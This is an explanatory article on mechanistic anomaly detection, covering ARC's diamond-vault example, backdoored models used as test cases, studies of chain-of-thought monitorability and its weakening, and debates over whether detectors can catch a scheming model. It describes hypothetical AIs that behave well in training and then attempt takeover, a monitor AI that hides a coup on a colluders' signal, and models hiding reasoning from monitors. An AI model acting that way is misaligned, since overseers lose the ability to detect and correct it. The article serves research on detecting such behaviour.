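# Detecting from a model's internal activations that it reached an output by an unexpected pathway

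## Why outputs alone do not show how a model reached them

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the task of flagging cases in which a neural network produced an output by an unusual internal route, even when the output looks fine. AI safety researchers proposed it because people mostly judge AI systems by their outputs, such as answers, actions and test scores. An acceptable output can have several possible causes inside the network, including some that nobody would accept if they knew of them. A detector therefore learns what the network's internal activations look like on examples that people trust, and flags new inputs whose activations depart from that pattern.

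### Layers, activations and latent space

A neural network computes its output in stages, known as layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. If x is the input, the first layer computes h₁ = f₁(x), the second computes h₂ = f₂(h₁), and so on up to the last layer, from which the network forms its output. These lists are the network's activations on that input. A large language model, which handles text as a sequence of word fragments, has one list for every fragment at every layer, and each list typically contains thousands of numbers.

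A list of d numbers also gives the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional space, which researchers call the layer's latent space. Inputs that a network handles in similar ways often map to nearby points, so a point's position can carry information about the computation behind it. Anyone who runs the network can record its activations exactly, but interpreting them is hard because a single coordinate seldom has a plain meaning.

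The step from activations to output discards most of this information. An image classifier with ten categories reduces thousands of numbers to one of ten labels, so many different internal states produce the label "aeroplane". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes two images that receive this label, one because it has the normal features of an aeroplane and the other because it contains a small checkerboard pattern that someone has secretly trained the network to respond to. If the second image also shows an aeroplane, the label is correct, and comparing it with the truth does not reveal that the network was responding to the pattern.

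### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard illustration. An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. It contains a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions to predict what the camera would show afterwards. People judge samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

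Many of those action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Suppose one of them leads to predicted footage of the diamond on its pedestal. The diamond may still be there, or the actions may replace it with a fake or make the camera stop showing the room. The predicted footage can be identical, pixel for pixel, whether or not the diamond is there. When it is, any rule that takes only the footage as input must return the same verdict in both cases, and more attentive judges cannot tell them apart either.

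If the owner installs more cameras, a thief has to fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues agree that many independent sensors are worth having, but they decline to rely on them because they may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. The owner would also be in the odd position of buying more and more equipment to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it, while that system keeps searching for whatever looks good on camera.

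There is still some hope of detecting the tampering from the predictor's activations. To accurately predict what a camera will show after tampering stops it from showing the room, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. Its activations therefore contain information about the tampering that is missing from the footage.

One could try to extract the predictor's internal information by training an additional output to answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two functions that would do perfectly in such training. The first translates the predictor's internal information into human terms, and the second works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage. Both give the same answers in every case that people can check, so those answers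 do not show which function the model learned. The two functions differ when there is tampering that people cannot detect, which is where the answer matters.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) instead proposes checking whether the predicted footage in a new case shows a diamond for the normal reason or for a different one. The normal reason is whatever produced the predicted footage in a set of cases where the diamond really did stay put. This method does not require anyone to list the possible kinds of tampering beforehand, or the predictor to answer any questions.

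*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* gives an example with the same structure as the vault case. An AI performs well during training only as a means to some other end, and turns on its operators once it is able to take over. Its behaviour in training would look like that of a trustworthy system. During the takeover, an internal estimate that the attempt will now succeed would be a new part of the explanation for its output.

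### Written reasoning as a partial remedy

Current language models often produce more than an answer. Reasoning models can write a long "chain of thought" before they respond, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, and developers run automated monitors over this text. This text contributes to monitorability, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which observers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If the chain of thought always recorded what drove the answer, there would be much less need to look inside the network.

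A model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. In an April 2025 experiment, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the measure is open to dispute. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in a 2026 conference paper that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

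Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out any working. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve this way. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier solved problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A monitor that reads written steps cannot check reasoning that the model does not write down. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not by design, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor over time. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI used looped Transformers in Astra, which send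 activations through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than that other companies might follow its example and build models whose reasoning steps are completely opaque to people.

Models have also gained more control over their reasoning text. In March 2026, Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* described a study by OpenAI and several universities that asked 13 models to alter their reasoning text, for instance by avoiding certain keywords. Success rates were reassuringly low, from 0.1% to about 15.4%. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.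 OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and in its alignment tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In some trials of a later OpenAI study, reported by the Russian business outlet Инк, the models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at getting past monitors.

Sometimes seeing a model's reasoning even makes a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame reports a simulated security exercise in which AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to review records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. The figures deserve some caution because OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. Other experiments found cases where the chain of thought revealed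 problems that the actions alone did not.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. OpenAI now stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Activations are an obvious candidate because a network has to compute them whether or not it writes anything down. Some researchers train classifiers on activations to detect one particular unspoken belief. Anomaly detection is less specific and checks whether the computation resembles what happens on trusted examples.

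### The detection task

Erik lists the components of a MAD task: a function, in practice usually a neural network; a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the network's behaviour is assumed to be normal; and a distribution of untrusted inputs, which may be normal or anomalous. The untrusted inputs are unlabelled. If they were labelled, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning, and one could train a classifier to separate the normal inputs from the anomalous ones. The task leaves out labels because people are worried about situations where the operators do not know what the misbehaviour would look like.

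Keenan and colleagues specify that the defender has the trained network and a trusted set of n examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), but no knowledge of the training process or the training data. The trusted set alone defines "normal", so a tampered example in it teaches the detector to accept tampering, and an innocent kind of input missing from it may later look suspicious. Some gap is hard to avoid, since people may be able to vouch only for easy cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) deliberately created this gap by fitting its detector only to easy questions and then testing it on hard ones.

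The detector derives a scoring function s from the trusted set. For a new input x, it computes a number s(x) from some internal measurement, often the activations at one or more layers, and flags the input if s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Choosing t is a practical decision, since a lower threshold catches more anomalies but produces more false alarms. Research on MAD is mostly about how to construct s, although the field has no generally accepted formal definition of the anomalous mechanisms that s is meant to detect.

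The information available to a detector also depends on when it must decide. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, distinguish two settings. In online detection, the detector learns only from trusted data and must judge each new input separately as it arrives. In offline detection, it also has the unlabelled test inputs and can judge them as a batch. The batch helps because anomalies with a common cause may resemble one another. A hundred inputs that deviate slightly in the same direction form a visible group, though each might pass on its own. Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to a developer who collects examples of bad behaviour as they occur and gradually reduces that behaviour. Online detection suits the harder, high-stakes case in which even the first instance in deployment is unacceptable.

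### Why researchers plant backdoors

Testing a detector requires known anomalies, but Keenan and colleagues observe that researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively in natural settings. Researchers therefore make backdoored models as substitutes. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but switches to a behaviour chosen by the attacker when the input contains a trigger, such as the checkerboard pattern or a particular phrase. Because the experimenter knows which inputs contain the trigger, they can check whether each of the detector's flags is correct.

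ARC recommends backdoors as a clean setting in which two qualitatively different mechanisms drive the same model, and researchers can reproduce this setting even in very tiny networks. ARC also expects recognising a trigger to be radically easier than searching a model for backdoors. The detector receives the suspicious input along with the model, whereas someone inspecting a model "at rest" must determine whether any trigger exists at all.

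A method that detects backdoors may not detect natural misbehaviour. Erik concedes that every benchmark with a known answer might be a bad proxy for realistic cases, and that it may be hard to find out whether it is. Backdoors differ from the feared case, a scheming model, in at least one respect. A backdoored model was trained on examples of its bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model would first show its bad behaviour in deployment, without having been trained on such examples. Training on examples may leave traces that a natural anomaly would lack.

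### Scores, error rates and rare anomalies

At a given threshold, a detector has a true-positive rate, which is the share of anomalies it flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of normal inputs it flags. Moving the threshold changes both rates, and plotting the first against the second for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve, or AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number.

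AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting as half. If two anomalies score 5 and 9 and three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 6, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Because AUROC compares one anomaly with one normal input at a time, it takes no account of how rare anomalies are. In deployment that can matter more than anything else. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, and that a detector catches 95% of anomalies with a false-positive rate of 1%. Among a million inputs:

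| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anomalous | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Of the 10,094 flags, 95 (0.94%) are real. In general, the share of flags that are real equals TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)), where TPR is the true-positive rate, FPR is the false-positive rate and p is the proportion of anomalies. The detector in the example is good by the usual standard, because its AUROC would be 0.97 even if it gave only two scores, "flag" and "no flag". For half of its flags to be real while it still caught 95% of anomalies, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 1% to just under 0.01%.

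About 105 false alarms for each real one may be tolerable, depending on what happens after a flag. Johnston and colleagues mention two uses, filtering out the anomalous episodes and triggering a deeper investigation. A developer who filters training data can discard an extra 1% of it with little harm. If a person has to investigate every flag, a service that handles a million requests a day would require about 10,000 investigations daily, and the 5 anomalies the detector missed would still go through.

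## What counts as an unexpected pathway

A pathway is unexpected if it does not account for the network's behaviour on the trusted set. Paul Christiano of ARC gave this idea a mathematical form in 2022, using a function, a set of examples and a new input. The function f returns a single number for each input. It combines an AI model with some property of the model's output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond in the vault will appear safe. On the set of examples, D, the value of f(x) varies around its mean, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to find out how much of the deviation

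f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new reasons.

Suppose that f(x) = a(x) + b(x), where a and b are the contributions of two parts of a network. On D, a varies around a mean of 10 and b is always 0. If f(x*) = 16, the deviation from the mean is 6. All of this deviation is normal if a(x*) = 16 and b(x*) = 0, a third of it is normal if a(x*) = 12 and b(x*) = 4, and all of it is new if a(x*) = 10 and b(x*) = 6. The total is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. A deviation of zero does not rule out an anomaly either, since a(x*) = 4 and b(x*) = 6 give the usual 10. Real networks do not divide into such simple sums, so ARC has been looking for a more general account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour.

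In MAD, a "reason" for an output is something in the computation that produced it. It need not be a purpose or a justification that a person would offer. Christiano sets aside reasons that lie in the model's training, such as the fact that a predictor shows a diamond because its developers trained it to match reality. After training, the weights and the input determine the output, so it should be possible to explain the output without mentioning how the weights came about.

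Keenan and colleagues ask whether the output arises from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it. Christiano's version of the question also allows for mixtures of the two.

Whether a pathway counts as unexpected also depends on where f begins and ends. Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, discussed this in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). An inventive way of guarding the diamond may count as a new mechanism if f includes the part of the system that devises plans. If f covers only the steps from the chosen action to the diamond's appearance on camera, the same plan can count as expected, because the camera still shows a diamond for the normal reason.

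### Unusual inputs, unusual outputs and wrong answers

Ordinary anomaly detection examines a product. In Xu's example, a factory measures its widgets and rejects any that are more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. MAD applies the same idea to the reasoning behind an output and can give quite different results.

Imagine a network that adds pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The trusted set is a random sample of 10,000 pairs. Each row of this table describes a case with exactly one kind of oddity:

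| What happens | Unusual input | Unusual output | Wrong answer | Unusual pathway |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| The network receives 5,000 and −4,000, and adds them in its usual way to get 1,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| It receives 1,000 and 1,000, and adds them in its usual way to get 2,000 | No | Yes | No | No |
| It makes a carrying error of a kind that it also makes on trusted pairs, and gives 812 instead of 822 | No | No | Yes | No |
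| It receives 417 and 384, a pair missing from the trusted set, and a hidden routine returns a stored 801 | No | No | No | Yes |

In the second row, the inputs 1,000 and 1,000 are ordinary, but their total is rare. Of the million equally likely pairs, only one adds up to 2,000, whereas 999 add up to 1,000. A detector that monitors outputs would flag the rare total, while one that monitors the computation would detect the usual addition.

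Xu uses addition in the same way. If a network has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has seen before, he hopes a detector will not flag it as long as it applies the same algorithm. Conversely, Christiano notes that a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous sample from D, and normally on an outlier. He is less concerned about a predictor that is simply wrong, because developers can correct it by training it on the new data.

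A correct answer can make an anomaly harder to establish, even for the person who set up the test. In a discussion of Erik's list of research projects, one reader proposed an experiment with prompts that force a language model to answer "170" to any sum. The forced answer seems to have a different cause from a calculated one, since it does not change with the question. But when the correct answer is 170, it is hard to know how much the output depends on the forcing text and how much on the model doing the sum.

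Most inputs that a deployed system receives are new in some respect, so flagging every new input as an anomaly would be useless. Xu argues that networks can handle new inputs because they learn forms of reasoning that apply across many instances. He and Filan consider an AI journalist that learns of an attempted coup in Russia, unlike anything in its training. If it looks at its camera footage and describes what is there, as it always has, Xu hopes this counts as the same mechanism. If it starts inventing things, or pretends that the coup never happened, the detector should flag it. Xu calls this account "handwavy", and it does not specify how similar two pieces of reasoning must be to count as the same mechanism.

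### One behaviour, two causes

Christiano suggests testing detectors on behaviours that a language model can already produce in more than one way. He describes each test with a behaviour X, a familiar cause A and a novel cause B. In one, a character in a story answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it has not learned the right one (A), or because it predicts that the character does not know the answer or would lie (B). The sentence in the story can be the same in both cases, but the model has the correct answer available only in the second.

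In another example, a model writes that one event occurred at 12:03 and then that a second occurred at 12:04. The model may represent the events as a minute apart, or the second as scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first. A reader who sees only "12:04" cannot tell which.

Christiano's simplest example is a model asked whether at least one of two propositions is true. It answers "yes" either because it classifies the first as true or because it classifies the second as true, just as a circuit might output 1 if either A(x) or B(x) is 1. This is easy to test. A researcher could pair a plainly true first proposition with a plainly false second one in the trusted set, then reverse the order for the anomalies. The correct answer would always be "yes", and the researcher would know which proposition was responsible, provided the model classifies such simple propositions correctly.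 Christiano also describes a model that has a character scream either because it represents the character as scared or because it represents the character as excited. Those cases are harder to label, since a researcher would first have to find out which representation the model used.

Calling an output "anomalous" doesn't imply that it is good or bad. These causes are all harmless, yet even reversing the order of two propositions can produce a mechanistic anomaly under the definition. The label also depends on which cases the researcher trusts. If the researcher swapped the trusted cases and the test cases, the normal cause would become the anomalous one.

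Such tests have an advantage over backdoors because both causes already exist in a model that nobody has tampered with. Erik thinks this might make them a better proxy for realistic problems.

### A partial map is enough

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain, in terms people can understand, how a network computes its outputs. A complete understanding would show directly why a network gave a particular answer. Jenner (2024) argues in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* that detecting an anomaly requires much less understanding.

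Jenner imagines a very simple predictor for the vault. It first predicts whether the diamond will be safe, stolen, or stolen with a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond. It then computes the camera image, which is the same for a safe diamond as for the screen. Researchers study this predictor only on action sequences they devised themselves, so they are sure that none involves tampering. They identify the parts that represent "safe" and "stolen" and see how those parts produce the image. They also notice other parts whose function they don't know and which never mattered in the cases they studied.

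The researchers' map of the predictor is incomplete, but in every trusted case they can use the values of the mapped parts at one step to explain the values at the next. When an input involves a screen, a diamond appears in the image that they can't explain from the map. Some unmapped part must have influenced the result, so they can flag the input without knowing that this part represents a screen.

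One could score this as |v − v̂|, where v is the actual value of a mapped part and v̂ is the value calculated from the other mapped parts that feed into it. The score is small on trusted inputs. If it is large on a new input, something outside the map has affected v.

The formula doesn't use the names "safe" and "stolen". Jenner moves from interpretability to detection by noting that the researchers needed to know which parts of the network mattered on trusted inputs and how they were connected, but never used their understanding of what the parts meant. A program could therefore search for this map of parts and connections automatically, and nobody would have to make it understandable.

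A method that doesn't use labels still has to divide the network into sensible parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) agrees that anomaly detection may not require deep descriptions of individual mechanisms, but holds that it does require confidence about what an individual mechanism is. Current techniques don't provide that confidence. Sparse dictionary learning, which breaks activations down into simpler features, can show which features are active on an input but not which mechanisms are, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms.

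A map can also fit both the trusted cases and the tampered ones. For example, if a network has learned to work out what a person would conclude from the footage, that computation runs as usual when the person is fooled. Jenner accepts that this is an important difficulty and that something more is needed when people cannot check the cases themselves. Human-readable labels might then be useful after all, since they could show that the map was about human opinion.

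### The argument for detecting harm this way

The argument that MAD could catch dangerous behaviour depends on four premises:

1. A network's output has internal causes that a person or a program can identify.
2. The causes at work on the trusted set are acceptable.
3. Harmful behaviour would need a cause that is absent from the trusted set.
4. A detector can pick up the difference.

If all four are true, the detector will flag harmful behaviour. It may also flag a lot of harmless behaviour, because a new cause can be benign.

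A model's weights and input determine its output, but identifying the internal causes in a useful form is harder. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into formalizing what an explanation is, finding specific explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a given instance of a behaviour is "because of" a particular explanation. Its author expected significant progress on the first and third parts, but had no simple story for why the second should be feasible and called it the natural candidate for the main technical risk. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi raises the related problem that, if some of what happens inside a network has no further explanation, it is unclear where the explaining should stop.

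Good outputs on the trusted set are not enough to show that their causes are acceptable. Johnston and colleagues point out that language models may act on complex cues that their supervisors cannot see. For example, a model may learn to flatter people because they respond well to flattery without realizing it. If flattery already shapes the model's answers on the trusted set, a detector will accept it, just as it would accept unnoticed tampering in that set.

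The need for a new cause is easiest to defend in cases of tampering. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, and the picture does not change. Normally the picture stays the same because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. During the theft the arrangement was not stable, and the picture stayed the same because the robber made a fake that reflects light in the same way. Christiano extends the argument to a replica that is perfect down to the last atom. The atoms of an undisturbed diamond stay in place because small fluctuations are too weak to move them. The theft was an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement stayed the same because someone engineered the theft to preserve it. Christiano thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it stays on camera for the normal reason, and he even finds it plausible to define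 any action that preserves that reason as "not stealing the diamond".

In the comments on ARC's proposal, Ramana Kumar objected that the explanation Christiano wants is about the predictor, not the diamond. The predictor might contain circuits that behave like a concept of object permanence on the training data without really being one. On some new input, these circuits could produce the usual picture in the usual way even though the diamond is gone. Christiano replied that this did not look possible to him, and asked for a concrete example that specified what had happened in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed. He also accepted that no one could settle the question confidently without a satisfactory notion of explanation.

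The premise that a detector can tell the difference is even more doubtful. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering.

### A deceptive model and its usual goal

Tampering changes how the world produces a camera image, but a deceptive model might turn on people without a comparable change in its goal. Christiano imagines people training a network to predict videos, but the network chooses whichever outputs it expects to result in the most paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it gives deliberately false predictions to help a robot rebellion, which it expects to result in more paperclips.

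Matolcsi objects that this betrayal happens for the "usual reason". A scheming model always does whatever is most useful at the moment for gaining long-term power, and at first that means behaving well. If the definition of "usual reason" is broad enough to include the betrayal, the detector won't flag it. A narrower definition might exclude the betrayal, but it could also cause many false alarms whenever the model encounters something new. Matolcsi accepts that some definition may avoid both problems, but says he never understood why ARC believes that one must exist.

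Filan pressed Xu on the same difficulty. Someone learning chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time. This can be described as the same reasoning as before only at a very high level, and at that level an AI that waits until it can take over, and then does so, is also doing the same thing all along.

Jenner had anticipated the objection. The model pursues its own goals both before and during the betrayal, but this does not sufficiently explain its output in either case, because it leaves out why the model considers that particular output good for achieving its goals. Jenner hopes that any adequate explanation would have to mention the model's belief about whether it can currently take over, which is different during the attempt.

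Xu works through a cruder example, which Filan had suggested. Each day an AI checks whether it has reached day 50, behaves well if it hasn't, and tries to take over if it has. Training covers only the first 40 days, and deployment continues to day 60. Any explanation of the AI's good behaviour during training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result, so the takeover part of its program never ran. On day 50 the result changes and that explanation no longer applies. A detector could flag this without knowing what the AI was about to do.

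In his version of this reply, Christiano proposes flagging an input if any explanation that is good enough for the training data fails on it. This avoids having to choose the right description of the model's motives. Suppose the model cooperates when a check c(x) is true and betrays people when it is false. One explanation of its behaviour includes the check, and another replaces c(x) with the constant "true". Both account for every output on the trusted set, because c(x) was always true there. On day 50 c(x) is false, so the explanation with the check still works, but the one with the constant wrongly implies that the model will cooperate. A broad explanation, such as "the model seeks power", may cover the betrayal too, but the input is still flagged as long as a narrower explanation covers the training data and not the betrayal.

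This answers much of Matolcsi's objection. A model's goal can stay the same while the computation that leads from the goal to an action changes, and the detector only has to detect that change. The same reasoning applies to another of Jenner's examples, in which one AI monitors others and usually reports their misconduct. If it says "all clear" during a real coup because it has recognized a signal from its fellow conspirators, the signal helped cause that output, which it did not do in the trusted cases.

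A problem with this reply is that many things are constant during training for harmless reasons. Xu gives the example of an AI trained only on data from before a certain year that then sees a later date for the first time. A rule that flags every departure from a constant would flag that date too.

The reply is also weaker if the check was not constant. Matolcsi suspects that a deceptive model might carry out small, invisible acts of subversion during training. Some of those acts could end up in the trusted set, and an adequate explanation of the model's behaviour there would then have to include the part of the computation that decides when to subvert. A much larger act of subversion later might use the same part, much as the adding network uses its usual algorithm on larger numbers.

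In this scenario, the trusted set consists of good behaviour from a model that is already scheming, even if it behaves perfectly during training. Jenner finds that scary, and would rely on MAD alone only with great confidence in the detection method. If the detector catches the betrayal, the operators can shut the system down and retrain it on that case. Christiano warns that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if people cannot judge the case even after the detector has flagged it.

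Matolcsi says the specifics are hard to argue about because so little is known about what the algorithm would look like. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives only its author's own views, adds that his criticism predates much of ARC's current work. Another researcher, now back at ARC, commented on Matolcsi's series that ARC has much clearer and more falsifiable answers to most of his questions about finding explanations than it had in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's new executive director plans to spend the next six months mainly on techniques for finding mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour and using them to detect and address misalignment.

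## Explaining normal behaviour and testing whether the explanation still holds

ARC proposes to separate normal reasons from new ones by explaining a regularity on the trusted set, such as the diamond's repeated appearance in the predicted footage. The explanation, π, describes how the network's weights and the trusted inputs produce that regularity. When a new input also leads to footage of a diamond, the detector calculates how much of this result π accounts for, and flags the input if π accounts for too little.

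A diamond on camera is worth explaining because it is very unlikely to appear by chance. ARC points out that an image of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, that several cameras show matching views, and that it looks like the same diamond from one moment to the next. Predictors can produce this agreement in different ways. A simple one might keep a list of objects and assume they stay where they are. A more complex one might simulate atoms and the light they reflect, so that the diamond's permanence follows from physics. These predictors need different explanations, even if they predict identical footage.

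π only has to be in a formal language that an algorithm can use, so people do not have to understand it. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 account of its research, π could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself.

### Heuristic explanations

ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which means proving that a program behaves as specified. A proof would be the most reliable explanation of a network's behaviour, but ARC does not expect to find one for a complex predictor.

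The behaviour of even a short program can be hard to prove. Suppose a program runs SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and outputs 1 if the first 128 bits form a larger number than the last 128. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, says that there is probably no short proof that this program outputs 1 on between a third and two-thirds of its inputs. But there is a simple argument that it outputs 1 on half of them. Each component of SHA-256 produces evenly spread outputs if its inputs are random and independent. If we assume independence at every stage, the final bits are random too, and neither half is more likely to be larger.

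An argument like this is a heuristic explanation. It relies on the presumption of independence, so it treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection between them. A heuristic estimate can therefore change when someone finds a new connection, unlike a valid proof, which stays valid whatever else people discover.

ARC gives a small example, a circuit that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. If the bits are random, each pair has a 1/4 chance of being all ones, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, because x₂ belongs to both pairs and only three bits have to be 1. Once an argument includes this fact, one can add the covariance between the two pairs, 1/16, to get the right answer.

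It would be easier to run the circuit on many random inputs and count how often it outputs 1. Neyman calls that an inductive estimate, in contrast to a deductive one based on the circuit's structure. Sampling is fast and usually accurate, but it doesn't explain why the circuit outputs 1, and an anomaly detector needs that explanation.

ARC applies this distinction strictly. Suppose a crude argument gives an estimate of 0 for a function's average output, and someone then runs the function on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. ARC wants its estimator to return 100/2ⁿ, because no structural argument connects those 100 inputs to the others. A deceptive model could behave perfectly on every input people tried, which is a reason for this strictness even though it seems perverse for an ordinary function.

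Neyman has tried to specify how an algorithm should evaluate such arguments. His estimator, G, takes a circuit C and a list of arguments, and returns an estimate

G(C | π₁, …, πₘ)

of the proportion of inputs on which C outputs 1. He wants G to satisfy a condition called linearity: the estimate for C must equal the average of the estimates for C with any one input bit fixed at 0 and at 1. He also wants it to respect proofs. If one of the arguments proves that the proportion is at most a half, for example, G must never return more than a half, whatever other arguments it receives.

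Neyman found an efficient algorithm that satisfies both conditions. But he also showed that no efficient algorithm can satisfy both and always return estimates between 0 and 1, assuming P ≠ PP (roughly, that some counting problems have no fast solution). An efficient estimator that satisfies both conditions may therefore give an estimate that a circuit outputs 1 on −20% of its inputs. Neyman isn't convinced that he has found the right set of conditions.

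### Covariance propagation and causal scrubbing

Covariance propagation is one way to build a heuristic explanation of a neural network. It tracks the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair of activations, layer by layer, without running individual inputs through the network.

Suppose the activations at one layer have means μ and covariance matrix Σ. If the network multiplies them by a weight matrix W, the resulting values have means of exactly Wμ and a covariance matrix of exactly WΣWᵀ. The network then applies a nonlinear function φ to each value, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. To estimate the effect of φ, covariance propagation treats the values as if they followed a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. It calculates the means and covariances after φ, treats those activations as normally distributed too,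 and moves on to the next layer.

For normally distributed values Zᵢ and Zⱼ, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, derive the covariance after φ as

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) cₖ(i) cₖ(j) Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ,

where k runs from 1 upwards and cₖ(i) is a number that depends on φ and on the mean and variance of Zᵢ. If φ squares its input and both values have mean 0 and variance 1, then c₂ = 2 and every other coefficient in the sum is 0. The formula reduces to 2 × Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]², so a covariance of 0.5 before squaring is also 0.5 afterwards.

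The result is a heuristic estimate because activations in a real network are not exactly normally distributed. For example, they cannot follow a bell curve, which has a tail on both sides, after passing through a function that removes negative numbers.

Covariance propagation is useful for anomaly detection because it breaks a network's behaviour down into terms that one can keep or drop. Take the network f = a + b again, but let b vary slightly on the trusted set. The variance of f is

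Var(f) = Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(a, b).

If Var(a) = 4, Var(b) = 0.002 and the covariance is zero, an explanation that includes only a covers 4/4.002, or 99.95%, of the variance of f. If f deviates from its mean on a new input entirely because of b, the same explanation covers none of that deviation. When ARC first described its proposal, it was trying to detect backdoors in the special case where covariance propagation correctly predicts the variance of a model's output on the trusted set.

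ARC also considered causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as a possible formal definition of an explanation. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what information each part carries. They then replace activations with ones recorded on other inputs, wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. If the behaviour changes anyway, the hypothesis is incomplete.

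In the earlier test with two propositions, where only the first is true on the trusted set, a researcher might think that only the first affects the answer. Swapping the second proposition's activations between prompts should then leave the answer unchanged, and on the trusted set it does. But if only the second proposition is true in a new prompt, replacing its activations with those for a false one changes the answer from "yes" to "no", so the researcher's explanation does not cover this prompt.

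Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by running the network on samples, while covariance propagation calculates an estimate from the weights. ARC expected the two approaches to have similar difficulties overall.

### The least that a good explanation covers

A realistic explanation has many parts, some of which may be bad. Even if nobody tampered with the cameras in any trusted case, the predictor may have given tampering a small probability in some of them. The best explanation of its predictions would then include tampering, so a detector that accepted everything in π would also accept tampering.

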